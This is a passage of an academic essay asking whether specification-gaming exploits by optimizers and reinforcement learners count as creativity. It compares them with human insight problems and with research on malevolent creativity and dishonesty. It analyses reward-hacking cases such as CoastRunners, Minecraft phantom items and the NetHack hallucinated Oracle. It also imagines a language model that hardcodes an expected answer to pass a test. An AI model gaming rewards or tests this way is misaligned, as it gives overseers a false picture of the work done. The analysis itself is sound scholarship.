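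Philosophers disagree about how people use the word "creative". In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul say that people are understandably reluctant to call even beautiful AI artworks creative. In the preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) report that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and that its use in news articles has also risen. They acknowledge that some writers who use the phrase may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase may also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" does. Better evidence comes from the philosophers they cite who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions. Those philosophers may be mistaken, but they have considered the question of agency.

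The requirement also leaves open whose agency is needed. Sims wrote the fitness function and started the program, so his intentional actions helped produce the tower. We could treat the optimizer as his tool, in the spirit of Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Pearson and colleagues object to a similar proposal about generative AI, because its programmers often don't foresee what it will produce and so, they argue, can't have intended it.

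A result can be non-accidental even if its maker didn't foresee it, as long as it is the kind of thing they were aiming at. Pollock couldn't foresee every splash, and Gaut holds that nobody can create by following an exact plan. Krenn was looking for complex entanglement, so the ten-dimensional state is a plausible result of his agency. Sims was hoping for creatures that moved in interesting ways, and the tower was an accident relative to that aim. Attributing the designers' agency to the search therefore works better for discoveries than for exploits.

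### Knowing why the product is good

Gaut says the creative process requires flair as well as agency. Paul and Stokes break flair into four parts: the agent must act with a purpose, understand the domain rather than apply rules by rote, judge whether a rule is appropriate, and evaluate the process as it unfolds so that she knows when to change course or stop.

Exploits show why judgement matters. A fitness function scores every candidate, but nothing in an ordinary genetic algorithm evaluates whether the function is a good measure of the task. A person who scored well on speed by falling over would probably notice that speed had stopped being a good measure of walking. She might fall over anyway, but she would know she was ignoring the point of the task.

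In *Can AI create with flair*, Helliwell examines whether AI can meet Gaut's condition. According to Pearson and colleagues, she argues that AI systems can possess skills, which she describes as accomplishments that can be learned and practised. A reinforcement learner improves through something like practice, but a skill doesn't always include understanding. One test of understanding is whether the producer can use the reason for its success in a new situation. A player who understands why the lagoon earns points will look for a similar spot on a different course. An agent trained on only one course may have learned where to turn but not why turning there earns points.

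### Spontaneity without intentions

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner says a creative process must be original, meaning the creator didn't copy the result, and spontaneous, meaning the process is partly independent of the creator's intentional control and existing knowledge. Anyone who could foresee the whole idea at the start would already have it and wouldn't need a further process to come up with it.

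Gaut accepts both agency and spontaneity as requirements for creativity. Although more control over a result makes it less spontaneous, the two are compatible if the agent controls only part of the process. For example, a painter can intend to make something new without knowing what it will look like.

A genetic algorithm has no foresight, so it literally meets Kronfeldner's requirement of spontaneity more easily than a person does. A critic might reply that only something with intentions can act independently of them. If lack of foresight were enough, a storm that carved a new shape into a cliff would also be spontaneous. The spontaneity requirement therefore rules out following a plan that is already complete, but it can't replace a requirement of agency.

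### Three producers compared

A language model may state a plan before it acts. For example, a model that has to make a program pass a failing test might first write that it will return the expected answer for the tested input, and then edit the program to do so. The table compares this model with a genetic algorithm and a policy-gradient learner.

| Requirement | Genetic algorithm | Policy-gradient learner | Language model with a stated plan |
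|---|---|---|---|
| Blind variation (Campbell and Simonton) | Yes: usefulness doesn't affect which mutations occur | Partly: earlier rewards make some actions more likely | Only slightly: training has made plausible fixes more likely |
| Originality and spontaneity (Kronfeldner) | Yes, if lack of foresight is enough | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear: the trick may come from the training data, and the plan may already contain the whole solution |
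| Non-accidental result of the producer's agency (Paul and Stokes) | No: it has no aim of its own | Doubtful: reward shapes its behaviour, but the update rule represents no aim | Possibly, if the plan guides the action |
| Purpose, understanding, judgement and evaluation (Gaut) | No: it has only a score for each candidate | Mostly no, though some learners also estimate future reward | Possibly, but each part needs its own evidence |

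A model's stated plan is weaker evidence of agency than it may seem, because the model might have made the same edit without it. Experimenters could swap in a different plan and see whether the edit changes. They could also describe a change to the test and ask the model to predict whether its trick would still work. If the edit changed with the plan and the prediction was correct, the results would show that the plan affects what the model does and that the model can apply the reason its trick works to a new case. That would meet much of what Gaut requires.

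Some philosophers would still deny that the model had intentions, because they think intentions must be conscious. Pearson and colleagues define the agency requirement in terms of consciously represented goals, but they also discuss Dennett's more permissive view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior. Assuming that AlphaGo Zero wants to win is a good way to predict its play against almost any opponent. Assuming that the trained boat wants points would be less helpful if the boat kept circling after someone removed the targets.

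### Tuning, ability and perception

On an intermediate view, an unintended result need not be an accident. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, compares a trained neural network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The tuning makes the strummed notes harmonize, whether or not the player intended them to. He thinks training tunes a network in a similar way, and experience tunes a songwriter.

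Pearson and colleagues reply that a single good result could still be a fluke, and that a machine that kept producing the same painting would not be creative. They suggest that creativity is an ability, which requires the producer to be organized so that it could make new and valuable things again, and not merely at random. Evidence of this ability includes repeated success, adapting to obstacles, stating an intention beforehand and explaining the result afterwards, but none of these is necessary. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but her planning and the many smaller feats within *Wuthering Heights* show that it wasn't a fluke.

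Layzell's genetic algorithm does fairly well by this standard, since half of its runs produced working oscillators. The CoastRunners agent is harder to assess. Once trained, it kept circling the same lagoon, much like the machine with one painting. But the learning procedure that produced it could presumably have found different tricks in other games, so if either had a creative ability, it was the learning procedure.

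In 2008 the computer scientist Simon Colton proposed that for people to perceive software as creative, it should appear skilful, appreciative and imaginative, so that they judge how it works as well as what it makes. A 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, described by Pearson and colleagues, gives this some support: people rated artificial producers lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. But perceptions can be wrong. A program could print a moving account of its intentions that had nothing to do with how it worked, and a viewer who found this out would have good reason to change her mind.

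Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, ask what would justify attributing intentions to a program. They note that creative programs generally can't explain why they create without ultimately referring to their designers' goals and values. The boat circled because circling earned points, and points mattered only because OpenAI had chosen them as the reward. For an exploit, this explanation is unsatisfying because it leads back to people who didn't want the behaviour.

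Some researchers who want to give a system reasons of its own look for a minimal model of intentional agency that does not assume a human mind. They draw on enactive artificial intelligence, which starts from how living things sustain themselves. Weber and colleagues explain that an organism's actions can go wrong in a way that threatens its existence. By contrast, the boat in the game CoastRunners repeatedly caught fire but had nothing at stake except its score.

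Weber and colleagues also argue that their self-adjusting Hopfield network, which other researchers have credited with minimal agency, meets the conditions for a creative process. The network found creative outcomes more often than chance only by learning, so its successes were not accidents. But a network that settles into a stable state has little of the understanding and judgement that Gaut requires.

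### The same product with three histories

We could avoid the question of agency by calling products creative without calling their producers creative. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley located creativity in the work as its audience experiences it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile similarly holds that judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from. Paul and Stokes object that "this is creative" is short for "this came from a creative process", so nobody can consistently call a product creative and deny that a creative process produced it.

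Suppose three laboratories end up with the same circuit, a radio receiver made from ten transistors and a board of switches. In one, a cleaner sets the switches by accidentally bumping into the equipment. In another, a genetic algorithm finds the settings, as Layzell's did. In the third, an engineer works them out because she wants a receiver. If creativity depends only on the product, all three circuits are equally creative.

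Now suppose each laboratory has to make a receiver for a different frequency. Bumping into the equipment again is very unlikely to work. The genetic algorithm has a reasonable chance if someone changes the fitness function and runs it again. The engineer can say which part needs changing and why. The algorithm is better than the accident because it is more reliable, and reliability doesn't require agency. The engineer has an advantage over the algorithm because she understands the circuit.

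The same exploit can also arise in three different ways. Three boats could circle the CoastRunners lagoon on exactly the same path, one because a fallen book has jammed the controller, one because OpenAI's trained agent is steering it, and one because a bored player has worked out that circling earns more than racing. All three get the same score, but only the player has decided to ignore the race. Her friends could accuse her of spoiling the game or congratulate her on her cunning, but neither response would make sense for the jammed controller.

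Judging only the product gives no way to distinguish the trained agent from the jammed controller, while a strict agency requirement may exclude both. It seems better to say that an unintended product can be creative if it came from a process that reliably finds new and effective solutions. We can then agree with Paul and Stokes that the process matters without accepting that it must involve an agent.

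### Which claims about exploits need an agent?

Sims's tower was new, raised the score and surprised him, and we can say all this without supposing that it had a mind. We don't need to suppose a mind to accept his warning that evolution would exploit any bug in a simulation either, since selection alone justifies it. To say that evolution found a creative way to move, we also need to show that the result wasn't a fluke, but we don't need to show that anything intended it.

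Other descriptions do require an agent. Cheating ordinarily means knowingly breaking a rule, so Sims is speaking figuratively when he describes his creatures' tricks as cheating. Credit and blame also require someone responsible, and calling an exploit cunning suggests that its producer knew what it was doing.

Lehman and colleagues' comparison with legal loopholes fits the exploit itself, which satisfies the wording of the objective but not its purpose. It fits a genetic algorithm less well, because a lawyer usually knows what the legislators wanted and looks for a way around it. A language model might be closer to the lawyer if it recognized that an edit would defeat the purpose of a test and made it anyway.

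## Human insight and the constraints nobody stated

Someone stuck on a puzzle may be obeying a rule that nobody made. Psychologists use "insight" for the moment when she suddenly sees how to go on, and one influential theory says she gets there by dropping such a rule. Exploits also break rules that nobody stated, so an optimizer that finds one may seem to have done what an insightful person does.

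### Getting stuck and getting unstuck

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed this theory, called representational change. A person who reads a problem forms a mental representation of it, which brings to mind knowledge that has helped with similar problems. Sometimes this knowledge is misleading, and she considers only moves that can't work until she reaches an impasse. Trying harder doesn't help, because the move she needs isn't among those she is considering. She has to change the representation, and the solution may then come quickly.

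The representation can change through constraint relaxation, in which the solver drops an assumption she had made but the problem never imposed. It can also change through chunk decomposition, in which she sees the separate parts of a chunk, a group of features she had perceived as a single unit, such as the two crossed lines that form the letter X.

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested both ideas in *Constraint relaxation and chunk decomposition in insight problem solving*, using false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Solvers had to make each equation true by moving one stick.

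| False equation | Solution | What the solver has to change |
|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | The assumption that a number keeps its value |
| IV = III − I | IV − III = I | The assumption that the signs stay as they are |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The assumption that an equation has one equals sign and says something informative |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The perception of X as a single unit |

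In the third problem, the solver takes the upright stick from the plus sign and lays it flat to make a second equals sign. The instructions don't forbid this, but in school arithmetic an equation relates a calculation to its result, and hardly anyone writes that three equals three equals three.

The theory also predicts which problems should be harder than others. Changing a number affects one part of the equation, while accepting a tautology changes what sort of statement the solver is looking for. Ohlsson's group expected people to give up the narrower assumption more readily, so the first problem should be easier than the third. They also expected the fourth to be harder than the first, because the sticks in X form a tighter unit than those in IV. Someone who has dropped an assumption once should find later problems of the same type easier. Four experiments gave results consistent with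 these predictions.

A short computer program could solve all four problems by trying each stick in every possible position. It would reach III = III = III without an impasse, because nothing in it requires equations to be informative. But its programmer has to specify what counts as an equation. If she makes it reject any line with two equals signs, perhaps without thinking about it, the program will never find the tautology. So a program can also have an unnecessary constraint, though here it came from the programmer's assumption.

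### Why "draw outside the square" is not enough

The nine-dot problem gives a less clear result. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to join them with four straight lines without lifting the pen. One solution starts at the bottom left and goes up the left column to a point above the square. It then runs diagonally down through two dots to a point to the right of the square, back along the bottom row, and diagonally up through the centre.

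In a study published in 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to draw outside the square, and most of them still failed to solve the problem. This suggests that the usual explanation, that people treat the edge of the square as a boundary, is incomplete. If that were the only obstacle, the advice should have made the problem easy.

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a rival account in *Information Processing and Insight* (2001). In their view, people can plan only a line or two ahead. They choose lines that cross off as many dots as possible, and check their progress by comparing the dots left with the lines left. The table applies this account to someone who goes around the edge of the square and someone who draws the correct solution.

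| Dots crossed off | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average needed per remaining line | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Going around the edge | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct solution | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two attempts are equally good for three lines. Someone who looks only one line ahead has no reason to abandon the edge until she has one line left, which is too late. Someone who could picture all four lines would see the failure at the start and have a reason to look elsewhere. This also explains why the advice helps so little. It permits many new lines, but she can't tell which of them to draw by counting dots.

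Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson replied in 2004 that the problem has several sources of difficulty, so removing any one will help only a little. If so, the assumption about the square may be a real obstacle even though dropping it isn't sufficient. The two accounts are compatible on this point, but disagree about how much of the difficulty the assumption causes.

The dispute matters for optimizers because they might do well at such problems either by lacking the assumption or by trying far more possibilities than a person could. Box surfing appeared only after 380 million games of hide-and-seek. The seekers never assumed that moving requires contact with the ground, even in the first game, so lacking that assumption can't fully explain how they found it.

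### Tacks, candles and five-year-olds

Functional fixedness is the difficulty people have in using an object for anything but its usual purpose. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, a person has a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that it burns without dripping wax on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a holder. People often miss this because they see the box as a container for the tacks. Demke and Ventura cite a 2003 experiment by Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar, who underlined the words "matchbook", "tacks", "candle" and "box" in the instructions. This doubled the number of people who solved the problem, presumably because they then considered the box separately from the tacks.

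Young children seem less prone to functional fixedness. In *Immunity to Functional Fixedness in Young Children* (2000), Tim German and Margaret Defeyter gave children a task that required using a box as a support. Six- and seven-year-olds were slower to find the solution if they had first been shown the box being used as a container, but five-year-olds were not.

The five-year-olds had little functional fixedness to begin with, so it would be odd to credit them with overcoming it. Demke and Ventura make the same point with a puzzle that begins 8809 = 6 and 1234 = 1, and asks what 6666 equals. The answer is 4, the number of holes in the digits. Mathematicians tend to look for a calculation, and a child in kindergarten, who doesn't have that habit, is more likely to see the answer. Demke and Ventura imagine a roomful of mathematicians who watch a child solve the puzzle and think her creative,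 then change their minds when one child after another solves it too.

### The analogy, premise by premise

The argument that exploits resemble insight goes roughly as follows:

1. The designer has constraints that she did not state.
2. The exploit violates one of them.
3. A person shows insight when she solves a problem by violating a constraint that nobody stated.
4. Therefore the optimizer did what an insightful person does.

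The cases that Dharna and colleagues collected give plenty of evidence for the first premise. The second is true of many exploits but not all. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, broke a rule the programmers had written down when they pushed a ramp through a wall.

The third premise is harder to accept because "a constraint that nobody stated" can mean two things. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, a method for getting language models to reason creatively, use a notation that separates them. For a problem P, they divide the conditions on a solution into requirements that have to stay fixed, H, and rules or assumptions that the solver may change, R. The allowed solutions are

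S(P, H, R) = {s : s addresses P while satisfying H and R}.

Their version of transformational creativity replaces R with a new set of rules, R′, and leaves H unchanged. This describes the matchstick problem well, because the ban on tautologies was only in the solver's R, and the people who set the puzzle would welcome her dropping it.

The tokamak controller, which held the plasma steady with coils meant for another purpose, dropped a different kind of constraint. The physicists wanted to protect their machine, and that requirement belonged in H although nobody had put it in the reward. A person who solves a problem by insight gives up a rule that the problem never contained, whereas an exploit breaks a rule that the designers would have included if they had thought of it. If the designers find that they don't mind losing the rule, the result is a discovery, so the analogy with human insight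 fits discoveries better than exploits.

A defender of the analogy might reply that solvers can't always tell H from R either. Suppose someone solves the nine-dot problem by covering all nine dots with one stroke of a wide paintbrush. She has dropped the assumption that lines are thin. Some people would call this brilliant and others would say she had missed the point, and the wording of the problem doesn't settle who is right. To the solver, exploits and insights can look alike, and the difference may depend on what the person who set the problem wanted.

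But the solvers also differ, because the person who finds III = III = III expected equations to be informative and gave up that expectation, while an optimizer trained from scratch never had the designer's assumption. Sims's simulated creatures, for example, evolved to fall over without first having to abandon a belief that animals travel on their legs. In this respect they were more like the five-year-olds than like an adult who finally thinks of emptying the box.

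Demke and Ventura build this difference into their test of creativity, which requires a system to favour a failing method before it favours a better one. They add that some programs only appear to revise their methods. For example, a program might pick random settings for a generator, try out several products, and keep the settings whose best product scores highest. A simpler program could get the same results by choosing settings and products at random together and keeping the highest scorer, because the first program judges settings only by their products' scores. Demke and Ventura call the first program "pseudo-transformational". They think the same is true of many reinforcement learners, since these only maximize average reward, except perhaps those with a further standard of their own, such as a reward for curiosity.

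This may be a little too strict, because an optimizer that starts with no habits can acquire some. The seekers had spent millions of games learning to climb in with a ramp. When the hiders began locking the ramps away, that method stopped working, and the seekers eventually replaced it. The episode includes something like an impasse, though the seekers gave up their own routine, not the researchers' assumption about how bodies move.

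### Does the insight belong to the designer?

The designers did hold the assumption, so perhaps the insight is theirs. Krenn's experience with the ten-dimensional quantum state fits Ohlsson's theory closely. The result was impossible if each crystal fired only once, as Krenn assumed, and he and Zeilinger were stuck until they dropped that assumption. Once they understood the result, Krenn told Dharna and colleagues, they could "immediately" extend the idea to many other cases by hand. In Ohlsson's theory, a change of representation should lead to this kind of rapid progress.

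Krenn could still have had an insight after the program gave him its answer. Demke and Ventura point out that someone who has been told the solution to the candle problem can pass the test from memory, which shows no creativity. But Krenn had only the design of an experiment and the number ten. He still had to find out why the design worked, and his assumption made that harder too.

Other designers had less to work out. The StarCraft researchers had been mistaken about what their agents were doing, but they weren't stuck, because they could see what had gone wrong once they watched the agents run out of bounds. Batra's team was in between, since seeing a humanoid slide on its hips was enough to correct their assumption about foot contact.

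Even if the insight was the designer's, the optimizer deserves some credit, since Krenn might never have questioned his assumption without the program. But "the constraint was relaxed" can then describe something that happened in the designer's mind well after the search had finished.

### Systems that start with human assumptions

The optimizers discussed so far start from nothing, but others start with assumptions that people wrote into their code or that they learned from training on what people do.

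In Gizzi and colleagues' example, a robot has to push a box onto a light switch, but its code assumes that a box can only be pushed to an empty destination. The physical world doesn't impose this condition. When the robot discovers that it can push the box onto the switch anyway, it gives up an unnecessary constraint that it had really been following. A system like this can therefore avoid the objection that optimizers never held the constraint, though only because someone built the constraint in.

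AlphaGo learned partly from professional games, which gave it its assumptions. Its Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and Silver says that Go players learn to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth. AlphaGo had presumably learned something like this convention from the professionals before departing from it. Departing from a learned convention is closer to what an insightful person does than anything in AlphaGo Zero's training, which used no human games.

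### Phantom items in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players collect materials and craft them into tools, which they need to collect better materials. An agent that tries actions at random is very unlikely to discover long sequences of this kind. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers gave agents a head start by having them imitate people.

The researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model that could work out from a video what the player had pressed. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and trained a second model on these to imitate the players. The second model learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it wasn't very good at crafting. It made a crafting table, which most later items require, an average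 of 0.19 times per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

The researchers also made an "early-game" model by training the broad model further on videos that tend to show the first few minutes of a game. They found these by searching their collection for descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The early-game model made two and a half times as many crafting tables and six times as many wooden planks as the broad model, but it didn't learn any new kinds of behaviour.

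They then trained both models by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe in ten-minute games. The reward rose with each item on the way. For example, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe were worth 1 point each, and a diamond pickaxe was worth 8.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from the broad model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without crafting one. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory fast enough will see the item appear among her possessions. The item requires no materials and is useless. The game doesn't count it as crafted, but the researchers' reward function checked only whether the agent had obtained it. The agent couldn't use a table obtained this way to make a wooden pickaxe, so the trick kept it from reaching anything that came afterwards.

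The agent that started from the early-game model did not do this. The researchers hypothesize that it already had a strong tendency to craft properly, so it soon reached the stage where real tools earned further rewards. If it later found the trick, using it would earn a quick point but lead to a much lower total for the game. The broad model's agent had a weaker tendency to craft, so it was less likely to learn how a real table could be used.

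This resembles MacGregor and his colleagues' account of the nine-dot problem, in which going around the edge crosses off as many dots in the first three lines as the correct solution does. Here, a real table and a phantom one earned the same point. The difference appeared only later, and the agent had to get that far to learn from it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a similar trap. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig down as soon as one has a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table needed for the next tool.

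The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the early-game model was trained, which affects how the experiment should be interpreted. Dharna and colleagues say the model learned only from the first few minutes of play, but *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes it as the broad model trained further on videos that were already in the broad collection. The two models had therefore seen the same human behaviour, and differed in how much weight their training gave to the opening minutes of play.

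Dharna and colleagues also say that the broad model's agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports that this agent got as far as furnaces and iron ore, which a player can mine only with a real stone pickaxe. It attributes the agent's lack of further progress to the broad model being very unlikely to smelt iron. The accounts may describe different runs. In the published results, the early-game agent did much better, earning a reward of 25 compared with about 13 and making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its games.

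A Minecraft agent that started with random settings had no human assumptions about how to play, but this didn't help it. It earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably.

The researchers needed to stop the other agents from losing what they had learned from people. During reinforcement learning they added a penalty for departing from the imitation model,

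L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ),

where π_pt is the policy learned from people, π_θ is the policy in training, KL measures how much the two differ, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When they left the penalty out, the early-game agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. But too strong a penalty would have prevented it from improving on its human models. They therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. After 4,000 rounds, roughly the number they ran, this leaves

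0.2 × 0.9995^4000 ≈ 0.027.

The researchers chose the schedule for weakening the penalty that kept the agent close to human habits. In Ohlsson's theory, a person gives up an assumption because it has led her to an impasse, but the agent's penalty would have fallen at the same rate however well it was doing.

Human habits have opposite effects in the two literatures. In the matchstick and candle problems, they keep people from the solution. In Minecraft, they led one agent towards useful tools and probably kept it away from a worthless trick. People have these habits because they work for most tasks, but psychologists choose insight problems for which the habits fail, which helps explain the contrast.

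### A hallucinated Oracle

A human-like sense of what counts as progress doesn't always protect against exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe Motif, a method that Klissarov's team tested on the dungeon game NetHack. The team trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, then used the reward model to train an agent. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon.

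It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of games, but without leaving the first level. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance at random. Eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

The designers had assumed that whatever looks like the Oracle is the Oracle. A person would know that a hallucination didn't count, but the language model's judgments of progress evidently didn't teach the agent this. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had helped their agent explore better and come across rarer features of the game. What the agent learned from people through the language model may therefore have helped it reach the exploit.

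### Testing language models for fixation

Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely than Sims's creatures to share the assumptions that make insight problems hard. But they have probably also read the solutions, since the nine-dot and candle problems appear in many textbooks, and a model that solves them may only be remembering. Demke and Ventura would call this proficiency, as they do when someone applies a memorized procedure to new numbers.

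A better test would use new problems in matched pairs. Both versions would need the same steps, but only one would encourage a misleading assumption, as a box does when it is full of tacks rather than empty. A model that did equally well on both would show no fixation. If it did worse on the misleading version, experimenters could check whether it recovered after a failed attempt, and whether pointing out the assumption was enough for it to solve the problem. Problems in which the familiar trick is wrong would also help, since a model might be fixated on the clever answer.

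Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's experiments bear on part of this, because one version of their method prompts a model to change the assumptions behind a problem before solving it. They tested the method on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using three open-ended tasks with ten attempts each. People and another language model rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness. The assumption-changing version did best on two tasks, managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and reducing peak electricity demand. Both had clear goals and few constraints.

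On 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, using the small model Qwen3-14B, the best version instead kept the assumptions fixed and looked for new solutions close to existing ones. It won 32.7 percent of its comparisons with other methods, while the next best won 25.5 percent. These tasks had tighter constraints, so there may have been fewer assumptions that a model could safely drop. The experiments are only indirect evidence about fixation, because they compare ways of instructing a model and don't measure whether it was stuck to begin with.

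The assumption-changing version sometimes found a worthwhile change to the rules but didn't carry its consequences through to the final hypothesis. People attempting the nine-dot puzzle can fail in a similar way, knowing they may draw outside the square but still not finding the four lines. Making the model reason explicitly about what would follow from the new rules substantially improved its answers in these cases.

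## Malevolent creativity and rule-breaking in people

Someone who solves the matchstick problem drops a rule that nobody made. People also break rules that they know others made and care about, sometimes ingeniously. Some psychologists have claimed that creative people are more dishonest. If a single ability produced both good ideas and cheating in people, one might infer that the same is true of discoveries and exploits in optimizers.

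### Intended and unintended harm

Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008), in *Malevolent Creativity*, describe the creativity of people who set out to harm others, with terrorism and crime as their main examples. An idea shows malevolent creativity if it is original, effective and intended to do harm. For example, a poisoner might find a new way to disguise the taste of a poison.

Psychologists use "negative creativity" for new ideas that do harm without being meant to hurt anyone. For example, an employee might work out a new way to take goods home without the stock system recording it. She wants the goods and has nothing against her employer. If a resentful colleague used the same trick to ruin the firm, it would be malevolent creativity, because the distinction depends on the person's aim rather than the amount of damage.

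Exploits that do damage are closer to negative creativity than to malevolent creativity, since the tokamak controller strained the machine without having that as a goal. Unlike the controller, though, the thieving employee has an aim of her own and knows whose goods she is taking. Many exploits also harm nobody, such as Sims's falling towers, which only used up some of his computer time.

### Can an ingenious cruelty be creative?

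The philosopher David Novitz thought a creative act must be intended to have real value for people, so someone who invents a clever new instrument of torture is being destructive, not creative. This is a moral version of the requirement that creative things be valuable.

Gaut and others reply that an idea can be good for its purpose even when the purpose is terrible. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley similarly define creativity as requiring new ideas to be useful for the purposes of whoever produces them. By this definition, the poisoner is creative for the same reason as a chemist who develops a medicine. A critic who thinks that "creative" expresses the speaker's own approval may object that this definition ignores the speaker's values.

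Novitz's view is hard to apply to inventions that have both good and bad uses. Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air led to both fertilizer and explosives, and the chemistry was equally ingenious either way. Novitz could answer that Haber meant his method to benefit people. But then two chemists who found the same method on the same day would differ in creativity if one hoped to feed people and the other to bomb them.

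The dispute has limited bearing on exploits. Novitz would deny that the CoastRunners boat was creative, but only because it intended nothing of value. Circling a lagoon is not cruel, so even if Gaut is right that wickedness is no obstacle to creativity, he answers an objection that few people would have made to the boat.

### Skill and hostility

The Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, which Ning Hao and colleagues published in 2016, measures how often people say they come up with new ways to hurt others, lie or play tricks in everyday life. People who score high also tend to be more aggressive. Because the scale measures frequency, it can't separate how inventive people are from how much they want to do these things. A kind person with a gift for practical jokes may score low because she rarely wants to play one.

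Other researchers ask participants for harmful ideas directly. A participant might read about a colleague who has treated her unfairly, then list as many original ways to take revenge as she can. Raters judge how original and how harmful her ideas are. Because everyone is told to be vengeful, even kind people can show this ability, though they may still hold back. People who do well on such tasks tend to be better at producing ideas in general and to have more antagonistic personalities.

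Malevolent creativity in people therefore seems to draw on both skill and hostility. An optimizer has no hostility, so it could have a counterpart only to the skill.

### Gino and Ariely's experiments

The best-known evidence that creative people break more rules comes from Gino and Ariely (2012), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*. They proposed that creativity helps people justify their own bad behaviour. On this account, most people want to profit from cheating but also to think of themselves as honest. Someone who can invent more excuses can therefore cheat more before her self-image suffers.

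In one task, participants had five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added to 10. In the first experiment, they earned 25 cents for each pair. They put their worksheets in a recycling box and reported their scores. The reports appeared to be anonymous, but a hidden mark let the researchers match each one to its worksheet. In another task, participants rolled a die in private and received a dollar for each point they reported.

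Some experiments measured creative personality with questionnaires. Others used priming, in which they tried to put people in a creative frame of mind by having them unscramble 20 sentences, 12 of which contained words such as "original" or "ingenious". In the table, β is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
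|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Creative personality and intelligence as predictors of cheating on three tasks | β = 0.51 for creativity and 0.06 for intelligence |
| 2 | 111 | Creative priming and neutral priming | 49 percent overstated their scores after creative priming, and 27 percent after neutral priming |
| 3 | 145 | Priming, when a lie was easy or hard to justify | Priming clearly raised the reported die rolls only when a lie was hard to justify |
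| 4 | 159 | Creative personality, when a lie was easy or hard to justify | β = 0.56 when hard and 0.27 when easy |
| 5 | 108 | Priming in people with more and less creative personalities | Priming increased cheating in less creative people (β = 0.48) but not in more creative ones (β = −0.02) |

In the second experiment, people overstated their scores by 2.71 grids on average after creative priming and by 1.09 after neutral priming. The standard deviations were 3.15 and 1.98. With groups of about equal size, the difference in standard deviations is roughly

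(2.71 − 1.09) / √[(3.15² + 1.98²) / 2] ≈ 0.62,

which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. It is surprisingly large for a word puzzle that took a few minutes.

The third and fourth experiments tested the explanation. Everyone had to report their first roll of the die, but the researchers told some participants to roll a few more times to check that the die was fair. Someone who rolled a six on one of these extra rolls could tell herself that she had rolled one. Gino and Ariely expected creativity to matter less for these people because they already had an excuse, and the results agreed.

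That evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The explanation and the fifth experiment both depend on interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Gino and Ariely report five such tests, and all five have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, just below the conventional limit for significance. Three come from the same experiment, so they aren't independent, but if the interactions were strong, we would expect some of the p-values to be much smaller. This pattern can arise without misconduct, for instance when researchers try several reasonable analyses, but it is a reason to want a larger study.

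The experiments also leave out the behaviour that most resembles an exploit, which is finding loopholes. Gino and Ariely mention that creativity might increase dishonesty by helping people find loopholes or make excuses, but they tested only the excuses. Their example of finding loopholes is lawyers' "creative compliance", which follows the wording of a regulation but defeats its purpose. Participants in the experiments cheated by overstating their scores, which takes no ingenuity, and Gino and Ariely say explicitly that they did not study whether people cheated in more or less creative ways.

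### The retraction and the misconduct findings

Gino and Wiltermuth (2014), in *Evil Genius?*, proposed that the reverse is also true and cheating makes people more creative. They thought lying makes people feel less bound by conventional rules, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dishonesty and Creativity*. In one of their five studies, 178 people played an online coin-toss game in which they could cheat, then had a minute to think of uses for a newspaper. Those who had cheated gave 8.3 uses on average, compared with 6.5 for the others.

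*Psychological Science* retracted the paper in 2023. That June, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) explained in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, on their blog Data Colada, why they believed somebody had altered the data. The spreadsheet was sorted first by whether the person had cheated and then by the number of uses. All 135 people who had not cheated were in perfect order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were out of place. One row with 13 uses was between rows with 4 and 5.

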